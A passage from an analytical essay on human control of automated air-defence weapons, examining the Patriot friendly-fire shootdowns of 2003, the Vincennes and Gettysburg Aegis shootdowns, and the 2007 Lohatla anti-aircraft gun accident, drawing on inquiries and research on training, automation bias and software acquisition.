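The effect of better training is harder to judge. An operator who knew that Mode 4 often failed and that Patriot misclassified tracks might have waited before firing at the Tornado. A tactical director who had practised with launchers on standby might have remembered what switching them to "ready" would do. But even with better training, the radios would still have been missing and the Tornado's IFF would still have been faulty.

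### The recommended reprimand

An Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the engagement. The board concluded that he had enough evidence to stop it even after the launch, since a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight.

Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted. He accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. The investigators knew that the track was false and had time to study the evidence, while the tactical director had to judge the track during what looked like a missile attack. Hawley also argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and that their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

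Hawley's defence excuses trusting a false track better than it excuses breaking a launch procedure. Poor training is a weaker excuse if the soldiers knew the rules and had time to follow them. But the public summary did not identify the procedures, so it is unclear whether the tactical director broke any. A reprimand also could not fix the arrangement that had turned his order into a launch.

White's father, an Air Force veteran who had flown in Vietnam, did not want anyone punished. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes him as saying, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible." The military took more than 20 months to release the findings because the head of Central Command had asked for a review. An official said she did not know the outcome of that review. Hawley does not say whether the tactical director received the reprimand.

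### The dangerous middle ground

American rules required "positive human control" over systems such as Patriot, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that the military often accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls. From this he concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

The claim is about whether the crew affects which targets the weapon fires at. If operators approve every engagement that the computer recommends, right or wrong, the weapon fires at the same targets as it would with nobody at the console. The operators are formally in or on the loop, but they prevent no errors. The claim fits a single engagement better than it fits Patriot as a whole. It is slightly too strong for the whole system because people could still change how they used it between engagements, as commanders did after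 the Tornado was shot down.

Hawley also writes that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", largely for the reasons Bainbridge gave. People lose attention when nothing happens, and then have to work out what is going on when something does. He thinks this sudden effort to catch up is what Vane meant by the minute of panic.

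He places Patriot in the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation. Manual control keeps operators busy, so they stay alert and keep their skills, while fully reliable automation doesn't require them to step in. In between, the system works well enough to leave its operators idle and out of practice, but they still have to step in for unusual cases.

Hawley's two claims call for different remedies. If the crews of 2003 failed because they were poorly trained, the Army should train crews better. If nobody can supervise such a system reliably, better training will reduce errors but not eliminate them, and the Army has to change the operator's job. The shootdowns support the first claim more directly, because the crews that failed were poorly prepared. They can't show how often an expert crew would have failed in the same position, so the second claim depends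 mainly on wider research into how people monitor machines.

Some organisations do dangerous work with very few accidents. Hawley mentions air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their staff stay wary and look for small errors before they grow. Their record is some evidence that people can do such jobs safely. But an air traffic controller directs aircraft throughout a shift, whereas a Patriot operator may wait days or weeks for anything to happen. Hawley did not think that Patriot units met this standard in 2003 or in 2017.

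He thinks armies need automatic weapons to defend against large missile attacks, but he asks for prudent use, which has three requirements.

Before 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system without question. Crews first have to accept that the system can be wrong. They should then build trust gradually and learn when it is reliable.

Crews also need expertise, which Hawley distinguishes from having completed a course. They should practise on hard cases that force them to think about how the system works. The Defense Science Board similarly wanted confusing exercises with "unbriefed surprises". For example, an instructor might show a crew a supposed anti-radiation missile that begins to slow down like an aircraft coming in to land, and ask what else it could be. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it takes several years of full-time effort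 just to become competent at such work.

Operators are most needed in extreme situations, which are the hardest to train for, and routine simulator sessions do not always build the skills required. Teaching method often matters more than the simulator's realism. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school tested one method on soldiers from a working Patriot unit, using expert instructors and prototype lessons that made the soldiers practise difficult tasks. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures, and his team had helped design the lessons. Patriot units later gained access to the additional training equipment, but the Army largely did not adopt the teaching method.

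Hawley's last requirement is that developers test a weapon with skilled operators while there is still time to change it. The Pentagon usually settles a weapon's specifications at the start and leaves most serious testing until the design is nearly complete. By then, a fault in how people and software work together is expensive to correct, and managers are tempted to call it a training problem.

### What the Army changed

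In Hawley's opinion, the most important change after 2003 was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and included incidents like the two shootdowns in its training. Instructors now teach soldiers to question the computer's classification and look for evidence that confirms or contradicts it.

The Army also added a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. When it is on, Patriot cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. This addresses the confusion in the F/A-18 case, because preparing a launcher can no longer release a shot by itself. The Army also tried out a new coordination centre at battalion level, similar in concept to the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis cruisers, whose crews have also made fatal identification mistakes.

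A later Army manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and according to the manual they typically use automatic. This rule protects a friendly aircraft only if Patriot classifies it as an aircraft. In 2003, the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and reported a ballistic missile where White was flying, so both engagements would have fallen into the categories that crews still usually leave to automatic mode. Weapon Safe and the Air Force's continued authority over Patriot's shots may protect friendly aircraft that the computer misclassifies.

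After the war, the Army tested new software meant to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. Crews trained for the trial from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley reports that friendly fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard, so the trial could not show whether the software or the preparation was more to blame. Hawley's team came under strong pressure to approve the software on the promise of later fixes.

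Army procedures made it easier to fix equipment than training. When a test revealed a hardware or software fault, the manager responsible had to produce a plan for correcting it. The evaluator could also report poor training to the commands in charge, but believed it had no power to make them respond. A few years later, according to Armed Forces Journal, the Pentagon's director of operational testing wrote that Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

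In 2017, Hawley still considered much of this uncorrected. The Army had not substantially lengthened training, and most of its changes were additions to old courses. Soldiers moved to other jobs before they had managed air battles long enough to become proficient. Crews in tests still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly in unscripted situations they had not trained for.

More recent reports give little evidence of whether this has improved. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Soldiers Conduct Operations in Support of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) shows that Patriot crews were working in a war zone again in 2026. According to Terrill's *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026), the Army planned to merge two Patriot specialties on 1 October into a new one for people who operate and maintain Patriot and THAAD, a system that intercepts missiles at higher altitudes. It hoped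 to recruit about 300 soldiers before the new specialty began. The change might keep skilled people with these weapons for longer, which Hawley wanted, but it might also divide their time between two systems and a lot of repair work.

In July 2026, a Patriot battery in Texas held an exercise to test its readiness. The 69th Air Defense Artillery Brigade's *Delta Battery conducts site establishment during operational readiness exercise* (2026) describes soldiers moving launchers, raising antennas and connecting cables. The exercise gave them no practice in deciding whether a track on the screen was a missile. However, crews need to set up quickly, and one exercise cannot show how the battery trains during the rest of the year.

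## Two shootdowns by US Navy cruisers, 1988 and 2024

Aegis, the naval counterpart to Patriot, defends American cruisers and destroyers against aircraft and missiles. In the late 1960s, the Pentagon studied whether the Army and Navy could share one system and decided it was impractical, according to Montgomery's *Trust in the Machine* (2019), a Naval War College study. The two systems stayed very similar, but the services trained their crews to use them differently. Patriot crews often let the computer fire, while Navy captains decided themselves whether to fire.

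In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an American fighter and narrowly missed a second one. People ordered the shots both times, so the cases test the assumption that a trained officer who controls the weapon will make the right decision, which the argument for human operators takes for granted. Neither case is a failure of autonomy, and neither shows how well a supervisor can stop a weapon that fires by itself.

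### How Aegis works and who fires

Aegis links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The radar can follow more than 100 objects while also guiding missiles. For each object, the computers work out where it is, how it is moving, whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water, and whether it has answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. They can then calculate how to hit it and choose a weapon.

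The crew controls this process with "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules. Sailors write them before a deployment, using what they know about the threats in the region, and should update them when the ship moves to another region. A simplified, invented rule might be:

*If a track is in the air, is heading towards the ship, is below 5,000 feet and gives no friendly reply, then treat it as an anti-ship missile.*

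An airliner climbing through 10,000 feet would not match this rule. A friendly fighter coming down to land on a nearby aircraft carrier might match it if the IFF equipment had failed. The automated decision would therefore still depend on human judgment, which the crew would have exercised weeks earlier when they wrote the rule.

With suitable rules, Aegis can detect a missile and launch one of its own without anyone intervening, which would leave its operators on the loop. The Navy normally keeps them in the loop by requiring a person to act before the ship fires. The Fire Inhibit Switch, which has a physical key, can also disable the launchers.

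Montgomery, a Navy commander, interviewed people who had operated Aegis, and they gave two reasons for this. They believed the decision to kill belongs to the commanding officer, even when other officers handle much of the work. They also did not trust Aegis to fire by itself. Crews did not fully understand how their rules interacted, and they knew that rough air or a nearby coast can make a radar detect objects that do not exist or miss real ones.

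Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. Her study opens with an imagined attack in the South China Sea, in which supersonic missiles sink a destroyer because Aegis needs the crew's permission to fire and the crew has less than five seconds to give it. She argues that commanders cannot make up for every weakness in a machine in so little time. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had more time, and their mistakes are harder to blame on time pressure alone.

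### The last minutes of Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was patrolling near the Strait of Hormuz with another American warship, whose crew saw seven Iranian gunboats speeding towards a Pakistani merchant vessel. The Vincennes sent a helicopter to observe them and opened fire after the Iranians turned their guns on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding writes in *Machine Failing* (2024) that the cruiser was inside Iranian territorial waters.

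Iran Air Flight 655 took off from the Iranian city of Bandar Abbas at 9:47 a.m., minutes after the fight began. For the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds, one team in the Vincennes's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights, worked frantically to sink the gunboats while others tried to identify the aircraft. They concluded that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them, and the ship fired two missiles, killing everyone on the airliner.

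According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the ship's Aegis data tapes showed that the aircraft kept a nearly constant heading, climbed steadily and sent a civilian identification code throughout. From early on, however, people in the combat information centre reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s.

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly announced some of the errors as facts before Rear Admiral William Fogarty had finished investigating. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared Crowe's statement with Fogarty's findings. The table also includes the identification code, which the crew reported.

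| | First account | Recorded data and Fogarty's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |
| Identification code | Military, associated with F-14s | Civilian |

Another American ship, USS Sides, was following the same aircraft. Its crew correctly decided that the aircraft was not hostile and turned to other things seconds before the Vincennes fired. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not fighting gunboats at the time.

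### Stress, expectation and a track number

The official inquiries attributed the mistake mainly to human error under stress. They explained it as "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a particular event unconsciously ignore or reinterpret evidence that does not fit it. The crew of the Vincennes were already fighting Iranian boats, so an Iranian air attack seemed a natural next step. Once somebody had reported a military code, a colleague who was unsure whether the aircraft was climbing or descending had a reason to assume that it was descending to attack.

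The errors in the first account lend some support to this explanation because they all made the aircraft seem less like an airliner. The account described it as lower, faster, further off course and more military than it was. If tired people had misread their screens at random, some of the mistakes should have made it look more like an airliner.

Later researchers have argued that too much information and awkward displays explain the errors better than a shared expectation does. Ding describes one reconstruction in which the problem lay in the track number, the label that Aegis gives each object. The airliner was first track 4474. The Sides was following it as 4131, and when Aegis matched the two records, it kept 4131. Aegis then gave 4474 to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman, and the display did not alert the crew to the change. When someone on the Vincennes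 asked for an update on 4474, the answer would have described an aircraft that really was descending.

Another possibility is that an operator mistook the aircraft's range for its altitude. Range falls as an aircraft approaches, so someone who saw 12, then 11, then 10 and took these numbers for thousands of feet would report a dive when the aircraft was only getting closer.

Ding treats the reassigned number only as a possibility. It would explain why several people independently reported a descent, but not why some of the crew began reporting a military code at the first alert. Expectation could account for both errors, though it is hard to prove what a frightened person expected. Both explanations could also be true, since a crew expecting an attack would have had little reason to question a number that seemed to confirm one.

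Fogarty found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. Whether the airliner would have been safer if Aegis had decided when to fire depends on the rules the crew would have loaded. Under a rule aimed at low-flying missiles, Aegis would not have fired on the airliner, but under one aimed at any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran, it might have.

No officer or sailor faced disciplinary action. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral Crowe said that the mistakes did not result from negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. A memorandum attached to Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows that Central Command had reported an administrative censure of one person, whose name the Pentagon removed from the public version. The memorandum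 directed Central Command to withdraw the censure.

Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays on Aegis cruisers. The display changes imply that the equipment was partly to blame, even though the inquiry had found its data accurate.

### The night the Gettysburg fired on its own side

In December 2024, the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts were in the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen and had been attacking ships. The Gettysburg was responsible for defending the group against aircraft and missiles. It carried the latest version of Aegis, according to public radio's American Homefront Project (2025).

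The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation on 4 December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown. Air Force Times used it to reconstruct the evening, giving times in Greenwich Mean Time, which is three hours behind local time in the Red Sea.

The confusion began before takeoff. The air wing prepared a briefing on air defence for that day's strikes, but the commander for air and missile defence had not fully approved it, and some units never received it. The Gettysburg had rejoined the carrier only three days earlier and had not helped plan the strikes.

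The carrier launched its aircraft at about 5 p.m. on 21 December. From about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., the Gettysburg was without Link 16, a data network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Americans had expected, so the Navy reassigned some of the returning strike aircraft to defend the group against drones and missiles. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the change surprised him. He called his superiors to voice concern.

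The threat was real. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who told TWZ, a military news site, that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. More drones were supposedly in the air.

As the jets returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the Gettysburg's watch came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18F Super Hornets were still flying, and either a person or a system on the ship had labelled them "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

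Between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., the Gettysburg fired a missile at each of two friendly jets. The first had been refuelling other jets. Its crew saw the missile launch and assumed the ship was aiming at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion and then another missile heading towards them. They accelerated, and the pilot kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed about 100 feet away, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet as a target but did not fire at it.

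### Equipment that the crew thought was working

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* details faults in many of the systems that could have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16 had been performing badly for weeks. The IFF equipment had several intermittent faults, including showing old information and failing to display replies in the encrypted mode that identifies military aircraft. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its own helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An American radar aircraft overhead was also having radar trouble.

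The watch on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. As with the British Tornado in 2003, a missing reply therefore seemed to be stronger evidence that the aircraft was not friendly than it was. A missing reply is strong evidence if working equipment gets replies from, say, 99% of friendly aircraft, but weak evidence if faulty equipment gets them from only half. The display can look the same in both cases, so an operator has to know the state of the equipment to judge a missing reply.

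Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the IFF were working properly. They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. Many of the ship's watchstanders told the investigators about frequent IFF problems, but information about the failures had not reached the right people, and the carrier group had done little about them.

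### Who could have stopped the shots

The investigators concluded that, despite the faulty equipment, people across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown (quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*). In their view, the group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for the duty to challenge a decision that looks wrong, even a superior's, and to keep objecting until someone responds.

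In theory this is a strong safeguard, because only one person has to speak up. Suppose that four people each have an even chance of spotting a mistake and objecting to it, independently of one another. Somebody would then object about 94% of the time:

*1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94*

The sailors in the Gettysburg's combat information centre were not independent in this sense. They had the same wrong labels on their screens and also believed that the IFF was working and that the friendly jets had landed, so junior officers had little reason to suspect a mistake and object.

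People elsewhere had better information. At 11:25, the carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that the group had identified as an enemy missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but the group's battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. According to TWZ, others called for a ceasefire, but their calls were unheard or ignored.

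The investigation found that the admiral in charge of the carrier group should have stopped the second shot, which may be asking a lot, since the two launches were only about a minute apart. In that time, somebody had to understand that the first target was friendly, realise that the cruiser was about to fire again and reach it by radio. As with the Army's treatment of the Patriot tactical director, investigators with a year to study the evidence may overestimate how much can be done in a minute. Still, five minutes passed without an order, so the second jet's crew survived because the missile missed, not because anyone intervened.

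The Gettysburg case only partly supports Scharre's claim that operators can at least prevent the next wrong shot. The operators took the second wrong shot themselves, but they held fire on the third aircraft.

### The captain and his training

Investigators put the heaviest blame on Hodges, although they did not name him. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly. But the investigators wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. He had "low situational awareness", meaning a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and his team could not help him regain it.

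That team had hardly worked with the carrier it was protecting. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the rest of the group. Over the deployment, the cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60% of their time at sea. An official in the group told investigators, "I would have liked to have a group sail longer than two days." The exercises had covered a list of tasks but left no time to find out what did not work and try it another way.

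U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, lists three contributing causes: too few opportunities to train together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16, so a reader who saw only the summary would think the crew had failed even though their equipment was working.

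The training faults differed from those of the Patriot crews in 2003. The Army had drilled its soldiers to obey a sequence. The Navy's investigators said that the Navy had trained and certified its sailors in forceful backup, but the sailors still failed to use it. They may have learned the principle without enough practice applying it to officers on another ship while under attack. Two days of exercises would have given them little of that practice.

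### What the Navy has said about accountability

The Navy blacked out the names and any penalties, so the public does not know who, if anyone, it punished. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" and added, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world." The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes the official on what such action can involve, from making a sailor re-earn a watch qualification to procedures under military law.

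Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025, about six weeks after the shootdown. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) announced that his successor had "relieved" him. In naval usage the word can simply mean that one officer takes over from another, though some reports of the investigation repeat it in a way that suggests the Navy fired him. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over Command* (2025) reports that Hodges had been in command since February 2023 and that officials said he was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances. When the Truman hit a merchant ship two weeks after he left, the Navy removed the carrier's captain within days and said publicly that it had lost confidence in him. It has made no such statement about Hodges.

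One senior officer, fleet commander Vice Admiral George Wikoff, did accept some blame in public. When he signed the investigation, he wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up from poor equipment and limited proficiency. He thought a proper assessment would have encouraged people to question more.

Secrecy also caused problems inside the Navy. An account by the pilot of the lost jet leaked onto social media. Investigators said this happened because the aircrew were upset, believing that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat and that nobody was being held responsible.

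### Careful Aegis crews and trusting Patriot crews

Before the Gettysburg fired, Aegis crews were a favourite example of how to use a dangerous automated weapon well. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre contrasted them with the Patriot crews of 2003. Both used highly automated weapons, but on his account the Patriot crews had let the machine's judgment replace their own, while the Aegis crews used automation to carry out decisions for which they still felt responsible. Montgomery's interviews, a year later, lend some support to this account. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also used the two systems as a case study of how an organisation's policies and procedures affect automation bias.

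The contrast draws on the theory of "high-reliability organisations", of which the nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks that Hawley mentions are standard examples. According to this theory, they avoid accidents partly because they defer to the people with the most expertise, whatever their rank. Authority can move between the top and the front line as needed, and an experienced operator may depart from a procedure to keep the system safe.

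The sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents" theory is more pessimistic. It applies to systems that are both complex, so that faults combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one fault quickly leads to another. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time to consult, but complexity requires local decisions because only the people on the spot understand the problem. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet both requirements and that some accidents were therefore inevitable.

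The Gettysburg shootdown weakens Scharre's contrast but doesn't reverse it. The Navy had kept a person in charge of firing, as he recommended, and the captain still made the wrong decision. The crews' well-known distrust of Aegis was also narrower than it sounded, because sailors might refuse to let it fire by itself and still believe the labels it put on the screen. When those labels are wrong, even a captain who judges carefully is relying on false information.

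A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that the Gettysburg and its group did not behave like a high-reliability organisation that night. They left known faults unrepaired, did not tell the watch about them and did not challenge the captain. This reply is fair and fits the investigation, but it makes the theory less useful as a guarantee, because until December 2024 an outside observer would have had good reason to count the Navy's air defence crews as high-reliability organisations.

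A single incident is weak evidence of how often Aegis crews make such mistakes. More than 30 American warships had been in sustained combat in the region, and the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. In 2003, Patriot units made eleven engagements, two of them mistaken. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the first counts attempted attacks and the second counts American decisions to fire, but they give no reason to think that Aegis crews in the Red Sea were as error-prone as the Patriot crews had been. Scharre may still be right that the Navy's habits are safer on average.

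The two shootdowns also show how hard it is to tell a crew how much to trust its equipment. The Vincennes crew misreported data that had been recorded correctly, so more faith in the computer might have saved the airliner. On the Gettysburg, the crew believed a tactical picture that was wrong, and more suspicion might have saved the jet. A general instruction to trust or distrust Aegis would have helped on one ship and done harm on the other. Crews need to know which information is sound at that moment, which depends partly on what the designers let them see.

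### Ding's case against the software

Ding argues that both theories start too late because they cover how a military runs a system it already has, while engineers and officials make the most important safety decisions years earlier, when they decide what the system will do. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that traced 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions to this early stage.

He criticises the "waterfall" method, by which the Pentagon has traditionally bought software. The contractor finishes each stage before starting the next, and an awkward display goes to sea if it meets the written requirements. Hawley criticised the same habit of settling the specifications first and testing late.

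According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways. Displays and controls are confusing, dangers stay hidden because the developers do not know how people will use the system, and the contractor often cannot correct the dangers users discover in time. His example of the last two problems is a Patriot battery's failure in 1991 to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Patriot's clock became less accurate the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

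The Vincennes is Ding's first full case. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe was an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of the system. Jaffe wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and how fast, but RCA left this out. During combat, operators had to compare two altitude readings taken at different times and calculate the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.

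The arithmetic is easy, since an aircraft that goes from 9,000 to 9,500 feet in fifteen seconds is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute. But the operator has to remember the first altitude, be sure that the second belongs to the same aircraft and avoid reading the range by mistake. Each possible explanation for the false report of a descent involves an error in one of these steps. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have prevented some of these errors, but if the track number had changed, the arrow would also have been for the wrong aircraft.

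Jaffe told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came back for a single meeting of a few hours. The officers who gave RCA their views were senior project managers who had no experience operating such systems. Later testing did not make up for this. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that crews in Aegis trials could guess roughly when a simulated attack would come, from where and of what type. Its report appeared three weeks after the shootdown, but the interviews took place beforehand, so hindsight could not have shaped the answers.

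Ding also found that the Navy's 153-page inquiry report refers to the Vincennes's captain more than 70 times and never to RCA. He notes that military officers usually run such inquiries and tend to avoid implicating the senior officials who bought the system. If he is right, how often inquiries blame operators depends on who investigates as well as on what the operators did.

Jaffe's explanation has limits. He was recalling arguments he had lost almost half a century earlier. He acknowledged that his managers had reasonably objected that the screen had little room, that operators might have too much to read and that the radar's beam could make the calculation unreliable. The waterfall method also cannot explain by itself why the Vincennes fired on an airliner when other Aegis ships, with software from the same process, did not. A fuller explanation has to include the gunboats, the expectation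 of an attack and the captain, whom critics have accused of pursuing the boats too aggressively.

Ding accepts that accidents usually have several causes, but he disputes that better training would have been enough. He argues that even a very experienced crew might have struggled with those displays, and that training would have revealed any faults too late to change the design. The strongest support for this would be a case in which the military bought software differently and had fewer accidents. Ding offers the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when the US Air Force used planning software that its developers could revise quickly in response to users. The example is encouraging, but nobody using that software had to decide in a few minutes whether to shoot down an aircraft.

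He published his article before the Gettysburg fired, so the shootdown is a useful test of his idea, and part of it fits the case well. After the accident, the Navy discovered that the problem between Aegis and the IFF was not confined to the Gettysburg or even to cruisers. Officials told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults. Crews had been fighting with flawed software, which drills on one ship could not have fixed.

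Other parts fit Ding's account of the 1970s less well. Navy officials praised how quickly the contractors corrected the software once they started, whereas that account would suggest that the faults were beyond repair. Information about the failures had also stalled among the sailors and commanders before it could reach a developer. The watch could have treated a missing IFF reply with more caution, without any new software, if someone had told them that the equipment was unreliable. The Navy has started 15 training initiatives alongside the repairs.

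## Automatic guns and the time left to stop them

Nobody stopped the Gettysburg's second launch, although it came about a minute after the first. An automatic gun can do all its damage in a few seconds. A well-known example is an accident at Lohatla, South Africa, where an Oerlikon GDF-005 anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise in October 2007. The evidence supports little of the usual account, in which the gun's computer malfunctioned and an officer tried and failed to switch it off.

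### What happened at Lohatla

On the morning of 12 October, eight twin-barrelled guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, and fired at ground targets up to two kilometres away. It was the battery's first day with live ammunition. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued, which was normal drill. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left and pointed down the row. One barrel fired 15 to 20 shells, killing nine people and injuring 15 among the crews of the other guns. The defence minister described the accident to parliament a few days later, and the government published the statement as *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

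The gun had two modes. In electric mode, the barrels moved freely within boundaries that a computer enforced. In manual mode, the crew aimed at a target and clamped the barrels in position. Lekota said that all eight guns were in manual mode. If so, no computer was choosing targets, and the accident was not a failure of an autonomous weapon.

### Software, a broken part or negligence

Within days, people began to suspect the software. An army spokesman said the gun, "which is computerised", had jammed and then opened fire uncontrollably. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, told ITWeb that he could not believe the cause was purely mechanical. In the mid-1990s, his company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defences, and he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers tied a rope between two steel poles to stop it from swinging,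 but the gun knocked the poles down. Young also said he had heard at the time that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, had warned against fully automatic control of this model.

His experience was relevant but came from trials a decade earlier, and faulty aiming software is a less likely cause if the guns were in manual mode. The theory still spread, with Boing Boing (2007) quoting Wired on weapons that "start firing mysteriously on their own" and Time describing the guns as robotic cannons. Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, thought a jammed shell might have set off other ammunition and spun the turret. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he insisted that "it is not a robot gone out of control". O'Halloran was also guessing, because the inquiry had barely started.

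In January 2008, a military board of inquiry found that a connection had broken between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about the failure or how to prevent it. The board checked the army's 48 guns of this type and found sheared pins in ten.

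If those ten pins were already broken in October, a battery of eight guns picked at random would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one gun with a broken pin. Crews had probably been firing such guns for some time without an accident. Two days earlier in the same exercise, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns. This suggests that a broken pin did not always make a gun swing and that something else, perhaps connected with the repair, also contributed.

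*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both software and negligence. Young then argued that somebody had been negligent, because the gun's end-stops did not seem to have been in place. End-stops are physical barriers that keep a gun from turning beyond a chosen arc. Young said they would also have disconnected the mounting's electrical and hydraulic systems.

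A mechanical fault is the best-supported explanation, since two investigations agreed on it and the army found similar damage in other guns. The finding that nobody was negligent is less well supported, because the announced findings explain how the gun could turn, but not why the clamp failed to hold it or whether the end-stops were fitted. Outsiders could not check these points without the whole report, which the minister's spokesman said the army was unlikely to release (Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report*, 2008). The report was still secret under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, when the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald asked about the fixed safety pins that should have limited the gun's firing area (Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*).

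### The officer who tried to stop the gun

The story of the officer comes from *9 killed in army horror* by Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), published the day after the accident. They wrote that an unnamed female officer went to help clear the jam and tried to shut the gun down, but could not "because the computer gremlin had taken over". They quoted no witness to this. Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated the story and credited it to one newspaper, the Saturday Star. The minister's later account differed on almost every point.

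| | First newspaper story | Minister's account |
|---|---|---|
| Guns in the row | 5 | 8 |
| Movement | Full circle | Swing to the left |
| Shells fired | Hundreds, until the magazines were empty | 15 to 20, from one barrel |
| Size of each magazine | 250 rounds | 137 rounds |
| Attempt to shut the gun down | Yes, by an unnamed officer | None described |

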